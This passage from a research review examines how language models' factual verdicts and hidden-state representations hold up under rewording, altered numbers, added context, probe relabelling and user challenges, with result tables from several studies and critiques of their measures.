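| GPT-4o mini | 85 | 93 / 57 | 81 / 68 | 80 / 75 | 79 | 25 | 11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87 | 86 / 69 | 72 / 88 | 70 / 82 | 91 | 63 | 11 |
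| Qwen3 32B | 84 | 86 / 59 | 74 / 78 | 62 / 80 | 85 | 43 | 16 |

The reported maximum drop in accuracy of 62% is in percentage points, and it is too low even for proprietary models, since masking lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy by 74 points.

Masks and minus signs cause the largest drops in score. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored higher when a random number replaced the original than they did on unaltered claims. This is possible because the replacement changes the right answer from true to false, and these models reject many claims anyway. Comparing how often a model accepts each version is clearer. GPT-5 accepted 76% of the unaltered true claims but only 11% of those with a random number, so it usually detected the mismatch. It accepted 67% of the claims with a minus sign and 80% of those with a mask.

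It is debatable whether accepting a masked claim is an error. A claim that a stadium seats "######" people contains no number that could be wrong, and the models could only answer true or false. Aarnes and Setty read the reasoning of two models and found that they often treated the mask as a placeholder and filled it in from the evidence, and that they tended to take the minus sign for a typo. The result for minus signs is also imprecise because it rests on only 51 claims.

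Spelled-out numbers are a better test of whether models miss real changes. Qwen3 32B rejected only 59% of false claims with spelled-out numbers, compared with 85% of those with a random replacement. But the false spelled-out numbers were usually only 10% higher than the original, while the false approximations differed from it by 40% or 50% before rounding. When Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned first, it treated the difference between 330,000 and 300,000 dollars as minor. The low scores may therefore reflect tolerance of small differences as well as difficulty with number words.

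Models also made the opposite mistake of rejecting true claims. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted only 44% of true claims when the correct figure was replaced with a range containing it. The larger models were mostly more than 90% accurate on claims that were false from the start, however those claims were altered.

### Showing the model altered examples

Aarnes and Setty then added six short examples to the prompt, including one that masked the capacity of Wembley Stadium, and reported results for Qwen3 32B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Qwen's accuracy rose from 16% to 68% on masked claims and from 43% to 76% on negative numbers. Gemini's rose from 55% to 75% on negative numbers but only from 26% to 29% on masked claims.

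All six examples were labelled false, so they may have made the models more inclined to answer "false". Qwen's accuracy fell from 84% to 79% on unaltered true claims, and from 62% to 44% on ranges that contained the right figure. True-or-false verdicts alone don't show how much of the recovery came from this greater inclination to answer "false" and how much from the models getting better at telling true claims from false ones, but AUC would separate the two effects.

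In a follow-up, *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, Aarnes and Setty (2026) tried training and tested a newer model, GPT-5.4 Pro. It showed the same pattern, correctly rejecting 90% of claims with a random number, 39% of those with a minus sign and 17% of those with a mask.

Fine-tuning Qwen3 8B on unaltered claims alone made it worse at noticing changes. It accepted 96% of the true claims but rejected only 9% of the versions altered to be false. After training on a mixture of unaltered and altered claims, it accepted 93% of the true claims and rejected 98% of the false versions. This mixed training helped most when the changed number was close to the original, which is evidence that the model learned more than how to spot obvious edits.

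The improvement did not extend to changes in the evidence. On pairs of Wikipedia sentences from before and after a revision, the fine-tuned model scored 78%, while the original model scored 91%. For example, the fine-tuned model labeled evidence of $24.9 million as supporting the claim that a film "grossed more than $25 million". It seems to have learned to check whether two figures are roughly equal, which is not enough when a claim sets a limit.

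### Surface changes with evidence supplied

Mamta and Cocarascu (2025), in *FACTEVAL*, tested changes meant to preserve the claim. They used FEVER, a large collection of claims with evidence from Wikipedia, and asked models whether the evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. The models received the evidence unaltered, so this, too, tests their ability to compare texts.

They compared three language models with BERT, which they had trained on the task. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The prompts for the language models contained no examples. In the last column, digits and symbols replace half the characters, as in "5candal is a M3xican band".

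| Model | Unaltered | Contractions | Numbers as words | Digits and symbols for letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 57.4 | 47.6 | 47.2 | 37.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 72.7 | 70.3 | 70.2 | 46.6 |
| Gemma 7B | 77.4 | 75.7 | 74.7 | 50.9 |
| BERT | 94.0 | 81.4 | 81.6 | 48.7 |

Writing numbers as words lowers scores by at most about 1 point more than changing contractions does. Llama's score drops 10 points and BERT's drops 12 when numbers are written as words, but both drop by almost the same amount when "did not" is changed to "didn't" or the reverse. Few claims are likely to contain such phrases, so contractions alone are unlikely to cause these drops. Some other difference between the original and altered files, such as spacing, may have lowered all of the scores.

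Even that comparison could hide a real effect, because the accuracy covers all claims, including those without numbers. If a tenth of the claims contained a number, a 10-point loss on those would lower overall accuracy by only 1 point.

Typos are a particular problem for numbers because swapping two digits usually produces a different number, whereas a misspelled word often remains recognisable. In one of Mamta and Cocarascu's examples, swapping characters turned "1997 was the year No Way Out was released" into a claim about 1979. The label remained "supported", so Llama and Gemma were marked wrong for refuting the new claim, even though it is false.

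Mamta and Cocarascu also conclude that all three models do better on claims without dates. Their figures support this for Llama and Mistral, but Gemma did slightly better on claims with dates under two of the three prompting methods.

### What a direct test would need

None of these experiments directly tests whether stored numerical facts survive rewording better or worse than other facts. In the closest one, from *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters for figures such as river lengths, building heights and atomic numbers. They worded each question in three ways, supplied no evidence and always took the most probable token.

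Lehmann and colleagues measured the spread of the three answers by dividing their standard deviation by their mean. Answers of 500, 1,000 and 1,500 give about 0.41, and identical answers give 0. The spread was generally smaller in larger models. However, they counted a missing answer as zero, so two answers of 330 and one missing answer give 0.71, even though the two numbers the model gave were the same. Llama 3 8B failed to give a usable number in 11% of cases on average, and in 48% for one attribute.

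They also asked the models to compare pairs, for example to say which of two rivers is longer. A model's direct choice was right less often than the choice implied by the figures it had given separately. A wrong comparison therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the figures. The experiment included only numerical facts, so it can't show whether they are unusually stable.

A direct test would reword numerical and other facts about the same subjects in the same ways, without supplying evidence. The table behind the True-False dataset is suitable because it lists each element's atomic number and symbol. An experimenter could reword statements such as "The atomic number of tantalum is 73" and "The symbol of tantalum is Ta" and compare how much AUC falls for each kind of fact, using both P(True) and new probes.

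The false versions would need to be equally hard to reject. Rejecting 74 as tantalum's atomic number may take more exact knowledge than rejecting 7, so the experimenter should vary how far the false number is from the right one and choose false chemical symbols that are about as plausible to the model.

If the model writes out its answers, the scoring has to accept equivalent forms. *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (Atta-Duncan, 2026) gave five models word problems with the same quantity written as a decimal, a fraction, words or a converted unit. Accuracy seemed to collapse under strict scoring, mostly because the scoring program could not read one form of scientific notation. After this was fixed, accuracy was 97–99.6%, but the models got every version right for only 85–98% of problems. The problems supply the numbers, so they test calculation and reading rather than recall.

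*NaijaFacts* (2026) provides part of the design for testing stored facts. It asks the same questions about Nigeria in five languages, with the same correct answer in each. Most answers are numbers from official statistics, and it accepts small rounding differences, such as 89% for 88.9%. Questions about figures that change, such as a city's population, would have to specify a year. Otherwise, a model could give different but correct answers to different wordings.

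## Cities, medicines and word meanings when other claims are taken as true

A model can judge the same statement differently at different times. Dies and colleagues study what happens when the model has to treat other claims as true, using a framework they call P-StaT (Perturbation Stability of Truth).

In the prompting experiments, they apply it by putting 100 other statements before the question. In the probe experiments, they put nothing before the statement, but label some extra claims as true and retrain a probe. The latest results cover 21 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families.

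### Real, fictional and invented claims

The statements come from three datasets that Germans Savcisens and Tina Eliassi-Rad built. Unlike the older True-False dataset, these include claims about things that don't exist.

| | City locations | Medical indications | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| True statements | 2,768 | 2,961 | 2,469 |
| False statements | 2,732 | 2,942 | 2,531 |
| Invented statements | 1,752 | 1,000 | 3,500 |
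| True example | The city of Surat is located in India. | Pentobarbital is indicated for the treatment of insomnia. | Hoagy is a synonym of an Italian sandwich. |
| False example | The city of Palembang is located in the Dominican Republic. | Vancomycin is not indicated for the treatment of lower respiratory tract infections. | Decalogue is an astronomer. |
| Invented example | The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates. | Alumil is indicated for the treatment of reticers. | Dostab is a scencer. |

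About half the statements of each kind contain "not". The researchers generated the invented names with a program that learned which letters tend to follow each other in real names. They then searched databases and the web and discarded any name that belonged to something real. A model has no basis for judging a claim about something invented, such as Norminsk, so it should neither accept nor reject the claim.

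Dies and colleagues added fictional statements for comparison. The cities, such as Quahog in Rhode Island, come from books, films and games. The drugs and diseases come from sources such as a mock medical guide to eccentric diseases. The words come from Dothraki, Na'vi and Gobblefunk, Roald Dahl's playful version of English. The researchers also recorded which claims are correct within the fiction, for example that Smallville is in Kansas and not in Virginia.

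Fictional and invented claims both lack a real-world truth value, but a model's training data probably mentions Smallville and can't mention Norminsk. To estimate familiarity, Dies and colleagues averaged the probability a model gives to the tokens of the last term in each statement, such as "India". These are the averages for the instruction-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B.

| | True | False | Fictional | Invented |
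|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.236 | 0.229 | 0.167 | 0.02 |
| Medicines | 0.378 | 0.363 | 0.057 | 0.03 |
| Definitions | 0.104 | 0.101 | 0.033 | 0.003 |

True and false statements have almost the same average, so the measure reflects how familiar the words are rather than whether the claim is true. The invented claims are the least familiar in every domain. The fictional average is about eight times the invented one for cities, but less than twice the invented one for medicines.

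Familiarity is not the only difference between the fictional and invented cities, because many fictional cities are set in real places, such as Rhode Island or Scotland, whereas an invented city is in an invented country. If the two kinds of claim affect a model differently, the cause could be the real place names rather than the model's memory of the stories.

### A hundred claims before the question

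In the prompting experiments, the model judges each statement as true, false or neither, first on its own and then after the list of 100 claims. The retraction rate measures how many of its correct judgments it gives up:

retraction rate = (true statements accepted before but not after) / (true statements accepted before)

Suppose a model accepts 500 of 600 true statements at first. After the list, it no longer accepts 250 of those 500, but it accepts 40 of the 100 that it had not accepted before. Its retraction rate is 250 / 500, or 0.5. The 40 new acceptances, which Dies and colleagues call expansions, don't affect this rate.

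For cities, the median retraction rate across models was 0.51 to 0.53 after invented claims and 0.17 to 0.27 after fictional ones. This means a typical model stopped calling about half of its accepted city statements true after being given 100 claims about places that don't exist. For word definitions, the median rate was 0.49 to 0.67 after invented claims and 0.29 to 0.34 after fictional ones. The ranges for invented claims cover two sets of claims, and those for fictional claims cover results with and without claims that are wrong within the fiction. The order of the conditions stayed largely the same when Dies and colleagues used lists of 50 or 20 claims, or a different baseline.

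These effects are large, but a model that changes its answer to fit the context hasn't necessarily lost the fact. A long list of statements about Norminsk and Jamoates could suggest that the questions are about an imaginary world, in which the location of Surat is unknown. A person who knows where Surat is might then answer "neither", which counts as a retraction.

The model could also become more likely to treat unfamiliar names as invented. After 100 invented places, it may classify a small Algerian town such as Reggane as another invention. This would explain why invented claims cause more retractions than fictional ones, many of which contain recognisable names.

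Instruction-trained models tended to retract more true statements than base models, while base models had more expansions. This fits the idea that context changes how a model interprets the task, since instruction training teaches models to infer the task from the prompt. It isn't strong evidence, because the tendency didn't hold for every model.

A retraction rate also doesn't measure how a model treats false statements, so it can't show whether the model has become less able to tell true from false or only more reluctant to call anything true. Comparing AUC before and after the list would distinguish between the two.

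### Changing the probe's labels

The probe experiments use sAwMIL (sparse-aware multiple-instance learning), which examines the hidden states of all the tokens in a statement, not only the last. Dies and colleagues first train the probe to separate true statements from everything else. They then move the invented claims into the "true" group, retrain the probe on the same hidden states and count the true statements it no longer classifies as true. They repeat this with the fictional claims. As a control, they use lists of random numbers with the same average and spread as real hidden states.

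The median retraction rates stay below 0.02 for cities, 0.04 for medicines and 0.08 for definitions. The next table pools the counts from all 21 models and gives the rates as percentages.

| Added to the "true" group | Cities | Medicines | Definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented claims (two sets) | 0.8 and 0.9 | 3.0 and 3.1 | 5.1 and 5.7 |
| Fictional claims | 2.2 | 1.9 | 5.1 |
| Fictional claims, correct ones only | 1.8 | 2.0 | 4.9 |
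| Random numbers | 1.9 | 3.1 | 4.8 |

Cities are the most stable domain and word meanings the least. Random numbers cause as many retractions as invented claims for medicines, and twice as many for cities. Fictional claims also disturb the city probe more than invented claims do, the reverse of what happened with prompts. Most of these retractions may therefore come from retraining the probe on a different mixture of examples, regardless of what the added examples mean.

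Despite the retractions, the probes accepted more true statements overall. When Dies and colleagues added one of the sets of invented definitions, the probes stopped classifying 522 true statements as true but started classifying 1,368 others as true. For cities, they lost 97 and gained 461. Putting more examples in the "true" group seems to make the probe more likely to accept statements as true, but these counts cover only true statements, so they don't show whether it also accepts more false ones.

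The choice of probe makes a large difference. Dies and colleagues repeated the experiment with the mass-mean probe, which draws its boundary from the average hidden state of each group. With random numbers in the "true" group, this probe retracted 40% of the true city statements, 54% of the medical ones and 79% of the definitions. They attribute these retractions to the probe, because adding a distant group of points shifts an average a long way.

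The same reasoning limits what the sAwMIL results can show. Changing the labels moves the probe's boundary but doesn't change the model or its hidden states. If the boundary moves easily, true statements probably lie close to it.

The probes were never run on hidden states from a prompt with 100 claims in it, so the two experiments also can't show that context changes a model's answers (a retraction rate of 0.5) while leaving its hidden states intact (0.01). Testing that would require reading the hidden states after the list, at the point where the model judges the statement about Surat.

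### Why earlier versions reported larger effects

*Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025), the first version of this work, contained only the probe experiments and covered 16 models. It found a much larger effect for word definitions. Relabelling the invented claims changed the probes' classification of 40.6% of the true definitions.

The figure of 32.7% for the same experiment counts only the true definitions that the probes stopped accepting. They started accepting another 7.9%. Both percentages are shares of all true definitions, including those that the probes never accepted. As a share of the definitions accepted at first, the retraction rate is 47%. The next table gives this rate for both versions.

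| | Cities | Medicines | Definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| True statements accepted at first, 16 models | 94% | 77% | 70% |
| True statements accepted at first, 21 models | 94% | 89% | 82% |
| Retraction rate with invented claims, 16 models | 2.3% | 5.8% | 47% |
| Retraction rate with invented claims, 21 models | 0.8–0.9% | 3.0–3.1% | 5.1–5.7% |

The number of true definitions retracted fell from 3,233 across the original 16 models to fewer than 600 across 21 models. Since the 21 include all of the original 16, the five additional models can't explain the drop. The probes or their training data must have changed, and the probes did become better at recognising true medical statements and definitions before any perturbation.

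The size of the groups may also have mattered. The definitions dataset has 3,500 invented statements and only 2,469 true ones, so relabelling the invented statements as true would make the actually true ones a minority of the "true" group. A probe could then do well in training by recognising invented definitions while misclassifying many of the true ones. For cities and medicines, true statements would remain the majority. The later version describes its perturbations as matched, which suggests that the researchers addressed such imbalances.

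True and false statements were also harder to separate for definitions to begin with. The first version measured the distance between groups of hidden states as the average distance the points in one group would have to move to turn it into the other. True and false statements were 0.40 apart for cities, 0.29 for medicines and 0.14 for definitions. Invented statements were a little farther from the true ones, at 0.58, 0.44 and 0.33. Fictional statements were much farther, at 2.28, 1.30 and 1.41, so a probe could put them on either side of its boundary with little effect on how it classified the true statements.

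The order of the domains also varied. When Dies and colleagues used a simpler probe, based on averages, in the first version, definitions had the fewest retractions of the three domains instead of the most.

### Which statements models retract

Averages by domain hide differences between individual facts. To look for patterns, Dies and colleagues grouped retracted statements that had similar hidden states. They showed Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 each group alongside nearby statements that had stayed stable, asked what distinguished the two, and merged similar descriptions by hand. The table lists some of the patterns and how many of the 21 models each one appeared in.

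| Domain | Pattern | Example | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Rare or archaic words | nard, rooftree, ptomaine | 19 |
| Definitions | Technical terms | *Pseudomonas* as a genus of bacteria | 18 |
| Definitions | Names shared by several people | Johnson as a lexicographer | 10 |
| Medicines | Nearly correct treatments | Morphine for colic | 12 |
| Medicines | Broad or narrow conditions | Doxycycline for bacterial infections | 9 |
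| Medicines | Rare conditions | Mucormycosis, a fungal infection | 8 |
| Cities | Names shared by several places | Lima in Ohio | 7 |
| Cities | Rare or unfamiliar places | Reggane in Algeria | 6 |
| Cities | Plausible neighbours | Rajshahi and Sri Lanka | 6 |

Some of these examples look false because the table leaves out the word "not". For example, Rajshahi is in Bangladesh, so the true statement is that it is not in Sri Lanka.

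Two problems seem to be involved. The model may never have learned the facts about rare words and places well, and its initial "true" may have been little better than a guess. Other statements are open to interpretation because they involve shared names or broad conditions. Ohio has a city called Lima, but someone who thinks of the capital of Peru will reject the claim that Lima is in Ohio. Similarly, doxycycline treats some bacterial infections but not others. A retraction can be reasonable when a statement is ambiguous in this way.

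Word meanings overlap, so a definition can be true in one sense and doubtful in another, which may account for part of the difference between domains. *Rigel* is both a binary star and a double star, and a model that accepts one description may retract the other. City locations are rarely this ambiguous, although Dies and colleagues found that several models retracted statements about places with an unusual political status, such as Dededo in Guam.

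The researchers acknowledge that this analysis is exploratory. The number of models that show a pattern measures how widespread it is, but not what share of retractions it covers. Rare words might also be common among the definitions that models don't retract, so comparing retraction rates for rare and common words would be more informative.

### A graded measure of stability

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, propose a score for each statement, whereas a retraction rate describes a whole set of statements under one change of context. They adapt an idea from the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb, who argued that a rational belief should stay probable when the believer assumes any other claim they don't reject.

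Their example is a model that gives equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also rates "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible. The two true claims look equally secure on their own, but the belief about Oslo is more fragile because the model also treats an incompatible claim as plausible.

The graded stability γ of a belief P is the share of these other claims under which P stays above a threshold t:

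γ(P) = (number of claims x for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of claims x)

Here x is any other claim that the model does not reject, and Pr(P | x) is the probability of P if x is assumed. Suppose there are ten such claims and t is 0.45. If the probability that Surat is in India stays above 0.45 under eight of them, and drops to 0.40 and 0.30 under the other two, γ is 8 / 10, or 0.8. Under Leitgeb's original criterion, this belief would be unstable, because its probability does not stay above 0.45 under all ten claims.

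Dies and colleagues estimate these quantities in four steps.

1. They train a probe with three classes (true, false and neither) and use a separate set of statements to convert its scores into probabilities.
2. They apply the probe to new statements. If "true" gets the highest probability, they count the statement as one of the model's beliefs. The claims that the model doesn't reject are those for which "true" or "neither" comes out on top.
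3. They set t to the lowest probability of "true" among all the beliefs. With three classes, this can be as low as about one third.
4. For every belief P and every claim x, they give the model the sentence "Given x, P" and use another probe to estimate the probability that the whole sentence is true.

To train the probe in step 4, the researchers gave each sentence the same label as P if x was true or neither. If x was false, they labeled the sentence "neither", whatever P was. They used 6,750 sentences, with equal numbers for each of the nine possible combinations of x and P.

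They tested 12 instruction-trained models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on the same three datasets, without the fictional statements. For each model, they averaged γ over all its beliefs in a domain. The median of these averages was 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for definitions. Eleven of the 12 models had their highest median stability on cities, while Llama 3.2 3B had its highest on definitions. Even for cities, some beliefs scored far lower than the rest.

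Larger models weren't consistently more stable. Several small models scored lower on medicines than larger ones from the same family, but this pattern largely disappeared for definitions. Instruction-trained models usually scored higher than their base models.

### What the stability score measures

The higher a belief's probability, the further it must fall to reach the threshold, so γ might just be an indirect measure of probability. To check this, Dies and colleagues used a flexible curve to predict γ from the probability of P alone. In the median model, the curve explained 46% of the variation in γ for cities, 39% for medicines and 47% for definitions.

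The same statements tend to be unusually fragile in different models, even after removing what probability could predict. When the researchers compared the remaining variation between every pair of models, 99% of the correlations were positive. The median correlation was 0.23 for cities, 0.30 for medicines and 0.31 for definitions. However, every model was given the same wording and the researchers used the same kind of probe throughout, so an awkwardly worded statement could have produced low scores in every model.

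The measure captures the Oslo example poorly because it gives every claim x equal weight. Each belief is tested against hundreds of claims, almost all about unrelated cities, medicines or words. If "Oslo is in Sweden" is the only claim that undermines "Oslo is in Norway", it lowers γ by less than 0.01. A score of 0.71 must therefore come mostly from claims with no logical connection to the belief. γ resembles the prompting experiments in P-StaT, which also test whether irrelevant claims affect a model's judgment.

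The difference between domains could also come from mistakes by the probe that the researchers use to decide which claims the model doesn't reject. Suppose this probe wrongly accepts a false claim about a medicine. The other probe has learned to label any sentence that starts with a false claim as "neither", so if it detects that the claim is false, it will lower the probability of every belief that follows. In a domain where the first probe makes more mistakes, γ would then fall for reasons unrelated to the beliefs being scored.

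The threshold is also a problem because it depends on the single least certain belief in a domain, so one borderline statement can shift the whole domain's scores. In the example above, a threshold of 0.38 instead of 0.45 would let one more claim pass and raise γ from 0.8 to 0.9.

Dies and colleagues warn against reading much into the absolute values. They also tried estimating Pr(P | x) from the sentence "x and P", with a probe that assigns probabilities to all nine combinations. The resulting ranking of beliefs correlated positively with the original one, but the scores clustered near 1. The ranking of statements within a domain is more trustworthy than the size of the gap between 0.88 and 0.71. Cities also come first with a different probe and in base models. The order of medicines and definitions is less certain because γ is slightly lower for medicines, but relabelling caused more retractions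 among definitions.

The probabilities are also slightly inconsistent with each other. Under the rules used for the labels, "Given x, P" can be true only if P is true, so its probability should never exceed that of P. At most 0.21% of the pairs satisfied this and three similar conditions exactly. The violations were usually small. To make the probabilities consistent, they typically had to be adjusted by 1.5 percentage points for cities, 5.2 for medicines and 6.2 for definitions. But γ depends only on whether each probability is above the threshold t, so even a small adjustment could change it when many probabilities are close to t.

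### Arguing with the model

Because γ is computed from hidden states, Dies and colleagues tested whether it also predicts behaviour, specifically whether a model abandons beliefs with a low γ more easily when a user disagrees. They paired beliefs that had nearly the same probability but different stability. For each belief, they asked the model for a true-or-false verdict, then presented three challenges in random order. The challenges expressed disagreement and were not drawn from the claims used to calculate γ.

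After each challenge, the researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to its original verdict. They defined movement as the average absolute size of the three changes. If the probability goes from 0.95 to 0.80, up to 0.85 and down to 0.60, the changes are 0.15, 0.05 and 0.25, and the movement is their average, 0.15. Increases count as much as decreases, so a model can have high movement without ever changing its answer.

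In each domain, the less stable beliefs moved more on average in 10 of the 12 models. The differences were small, with medians of 0.011 for cities, 0.026 for medicines and 0.022 for definitions. Across the 36 combinations of model and domain, the 95% confidence interval for the difference was entirely above zero in 11, entirely below zero in one, and included zero in 24.

The consistent direction of the results is better evidence than any single result. Such consistency would be very unlikely if each combination were an independent coin toss, but the combinations aren't independent, because the models judged overlapping sets of statements and some come from the same family. γ seems to be weakly connected to how much a model's confidence moves when challenged. The effect, about 0.02 per challenge, is too small to predict which facts a model will abandon after a challenge.

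A model should sometimes change its beliefs. The beliefs in this experiment include the model's mistakes as well as true statements, and a model that has accepted a false claim should reconsider when someone objects. Dies and colleagues therefore treat γ as a description of a model's beliefs rather than something developers should maximise.

### When the conversation changes the answer

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) followed the hidden states of Gemma 3 27B while a context was changing its answers, which none of the experiments above did. Their conversations reversed the model's answers about the topic under discussion, but its accuracy on general factual questions stayed at 95%.

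Accuracy fell only on facts related to the conversation's topic, as one would expect if the model had adopted the conversation's assumptions. If a long or strange context had damaged the model's general ability to tell true from false, accuracy on unrelated facts should have fallen too. The models that stopped accepting half of their city statements after reading about invented cities could also have adopted the assumptions of their context. One could test this by asking about medicines after presenting the invented cities, since a list of imaginary places gives a model little reason to change its answers about medicines.

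## Whether the hidden state stays the same when a fact is asked in different ways

Most of the experiments so far test whether a model or a probe still gives the right verdict after a perturbation. Many different hidden states can lead to the same answer, so Shi and colleagues measured how far the hidden states themselves move.

Their benchmark, EpiStableBench, contains 2,592 facts of 21 types and 1,819 mathematics problems. Each of these 4,411 items has a standard question and variants that change the wording, format, surrounding context or language, for a total of 76,766 queries. For example, one fact is that the writer Aagje Deken's native language was Dutch, and "Dutch" has to remain the right answer in every version. ChatGPT-5.6 Sol wrote the translated queries. Twenty people then screened the dataset, but each checked a different part, so their rate of agreement is unknown.

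The main experiment covers 16 open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters from the Qwen 2.5, OLMo 2, Gemma 3 and Llama families. The models write out an answer instead of classifying a statement as true or false.

### Two measures of stability

The first measure, latent state stability (LSS), describes how well a single fact keeps its place among the others. Shi and colleagues calculate it as follows:

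1. They record the hidden state at the last token of each query, just before the answer begins, and average the states for one fact under each condition.
2. They find the shift, rotation and rescaling that best line up other facts' states under that condition with the same facts' states for the standard question. They apply this correction to the fact in question, which removes the movement common to all facts.
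3. They measure how far the corrected state still is from the fact's state for the standard question, and divide by the typical distance between two facts of the same type.
4. They take the median over the conditions and average it over the last quarter of the model's layers.

For one condition t, the result of step 3 is

d = ‖A(vₜ) − v₀‖ / β

where v₀ and vₜ are the fact's average states for the standard question and under condition t, A is the correction, and β is the typical distance. If D is the result of step 4, then

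LSS = 1 / (1 + D)

If a hidden state had only two numbers, a fact's state might be (3, 4) for the standard question and (13, 12) after translation. If translation adds 10 to the first number for facts in general, the corrected state is (3, 12), which is 8 away from the original. If two facts of this type are typically 10 apart, d is 8 / 10, or 0.8. If d is 0.2 for paraphrase, 0.3 for format and 0.5 for context, the median of the four values is 0.4 and LSS is 1 / (1 + 0.4), or about 0.71. An LSS of 1 means that the fact's state moved only as other facts' states did, and 0.5 means that, after the correction, it moved as far as the typical distance to a different fact.

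The median can hide a severe problem that occurs in only one condition. If d after translation were 3 instead of 0.8, the median would still be 0.4, so the fact would get the same score.

The second measure, knowledge topology stability (KTS), describes a whole type of fact. Shi and colleagues calculate the distance between the hidden states of every pair of facts of that type, under each of two conditions. They then use Spearman's correlation to compare how the distances rank in the two conditions. For example, the state for Surat might be closer to the one for Mumbai than to the one for Oslo when the question is in English. If this and all the other comparisons come out the same in Hindi, the correlation is 1. KTS is the average of these correlations over pairs of conditions and over layers. Small shifts in many facts' states can therefore change KTS more than a large shift in one.

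As a check, Shi and colleagues replaced some queries with questions about a different fact of the same type. This changed LSS by 0.44 to 0.47, while rewordings and added prefixes changed it by 0.12 to 0.27. LSS therefore responds mainly to which fact the question is about, but some harmless changes had about half as much effect as changing the fact.

### Stable facts and later accuracy

Among the items that Qwen 2.5 7B answered correctly in the standard version, its accuracy on other versions was 83.8% for stable items and 66.3% for unstable ones. The gap between types of fact was larger, with 90.1% accuracy for types with high KTS and 65.8% for types with low KTS.

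However, much of this difference is already visible in the model's output. For Qwen 2.5 7B, a predictor that used only features of the output distinguished later failures from successes with an AUC of 0.715. Adding LSS raised the AUC to 0.717, and adding both measures raised it to 0.733. For the 3B version, adding both measures raised it from 0.599 to 0.615. When a model knows a fact well, it probably both answers confidently and has a stable hidden state, so measuring the hidden state adds little to the prediction.

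Most of the movement is common to all facts, since the correction in step 2 removes 93–96% of the squared distance that states move between conditions. The remaining 4–7% still contains information about individual facts. Including it when predicting which answers would change raised AUC by 1.2 points on a 100-point scale, but by only 0.11 points when Shi and colleagues applied the correction for the wrong condition.

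The effect of a change in the hidden state also depends on how close the state already was to producing a different answer. *How Stable is the Next Token?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues) proposes a measure of how far a hidden state can move before the model's preferred next token changes significantly. If that distance is large, a fact could have a low LSS and the model could still give the same answer to every rewording.

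### Larger models and other languages

Larger models gave more correct answers but weren't consistently more stable. Shi and colleagues found the same when they tested 43 more models, six of which appear below.

| Model | Accuracy | LSS | KTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 135M | 59% | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 86% | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Phi-2 | 89% | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Phi-4 | 92% | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Yi 1.5 6B | 93% | 0.56 | 0.82 |
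| Yi 1.5 34B | 96% | 0.58 | 0.80 |

Both measures rise with size in SmolLM2, but Phi-4 is less stable than the smaller and less accurate Phi-2. Across all 43 models, accuracy correlates weakly with LSS (about 0.26) and more strongly with KTS (about 0.61). More accurate models therefore tend to preserve the arrangement of facts better, although there are many exceptions.

Rankings of models by LSS depend heavily on how researchers process the hidden states. Shi and colleagues use J-Lens, which maps states from different layers into a common space. When they used the raw states instead, the new ranking of models had a correlation of only 0.47 with the original. The ranking of individual items changed much less, with a correlation of 0.82, so comparisons between facts are more reliable than comparisons between models.

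Translation did the most harm. Accuracy dropped sharply in several model families, and the hidden states also shifted substantially. Under some other conditions, the hidden states shifted noticeably but accuracy hardly changed.

### Putting the original hidden state back

These correlations don't show that changes in the hidden state cause errors. A model may have learned some facts poorly, which could make both their hidden states and their answers unreliable. Shi and colleagues therefore used activation patching, in which they replaced a hidden state with one from another run of the model and checked how the output changed.

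The researchers gave the model a variation of a standard question and, at one layer, replaced the last token's hidden state with the one from the standard question. As a control, they used the state from a standard question about a different fact of the same type. The table shows how often each replacement recovered the right answer.

| Position of the layer | State from the same fact | State from a different fact |
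|---|---|---|
| 40–50% of the way through | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| 50–75% | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Last quarter | 0.87 | 0.07 |

In the last quarter of the layers, the replacement has to come from the right fact. This shows that the states used to calculate LSS affect the answer, which correlations could not establish.

The last token's state in the final layer completely determines the first token of the answer, so restoring the original state there must bring back the original first token. High recovery in late layers is therefore partly built into the test and doesn't show where the error began. The model could have gone wrong in an earlier layer and carried the error into the later ones.

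Yu and colleagues examined three failures of Qwen 2.5 3B in which the difference also appeared in the later layers. There, the model's preference for the right answer grew when it was given the original question but shifted toward the wrong answer when it was given a paraphrase. They chose these cases as illustrations, so it isn't clear how typical the cases are.

The middle layers are harder to explain, because the state from a different fact helped almost as often there as the state from the right fact. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) offer a likely reason in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*. They trained two copies of Pythia-410M, a model with 410 million parameters, on capitals of fictional countries. One copy first saw a set of facts in five forms, such as questions and dialogues, while the other saw them only as statements. Both copies then learned 1,000 new capitals from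 the same statements.

Both copies completed "The capital of X is" correctly for more than 99% of the new facts they were tested on. When the prompt was "- Capital of X:", which neither had seen in training, the first copy was right 97.7% of the time and the second was never right. The second copy had learned the capitals but could not produce them from that kind of prompt, even after training four times as long on the new facts.

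Jang and colleagues then replaced the hidden state just before the answer, as Shi and colleagues had done. At layer 4 of 24, inserting the state from "The capital of X is" raised the second copy's accuracy on the list-style prompt from 0% to 96.3%. A state from a prompt about a different country worked almost as well (95.1%), as did one from a question about currency (94.6%). A random state of the same size had no effect. In these early layers, the replacement mostly seems to supply information about what kind of answer should come next, which is similar for many facts.

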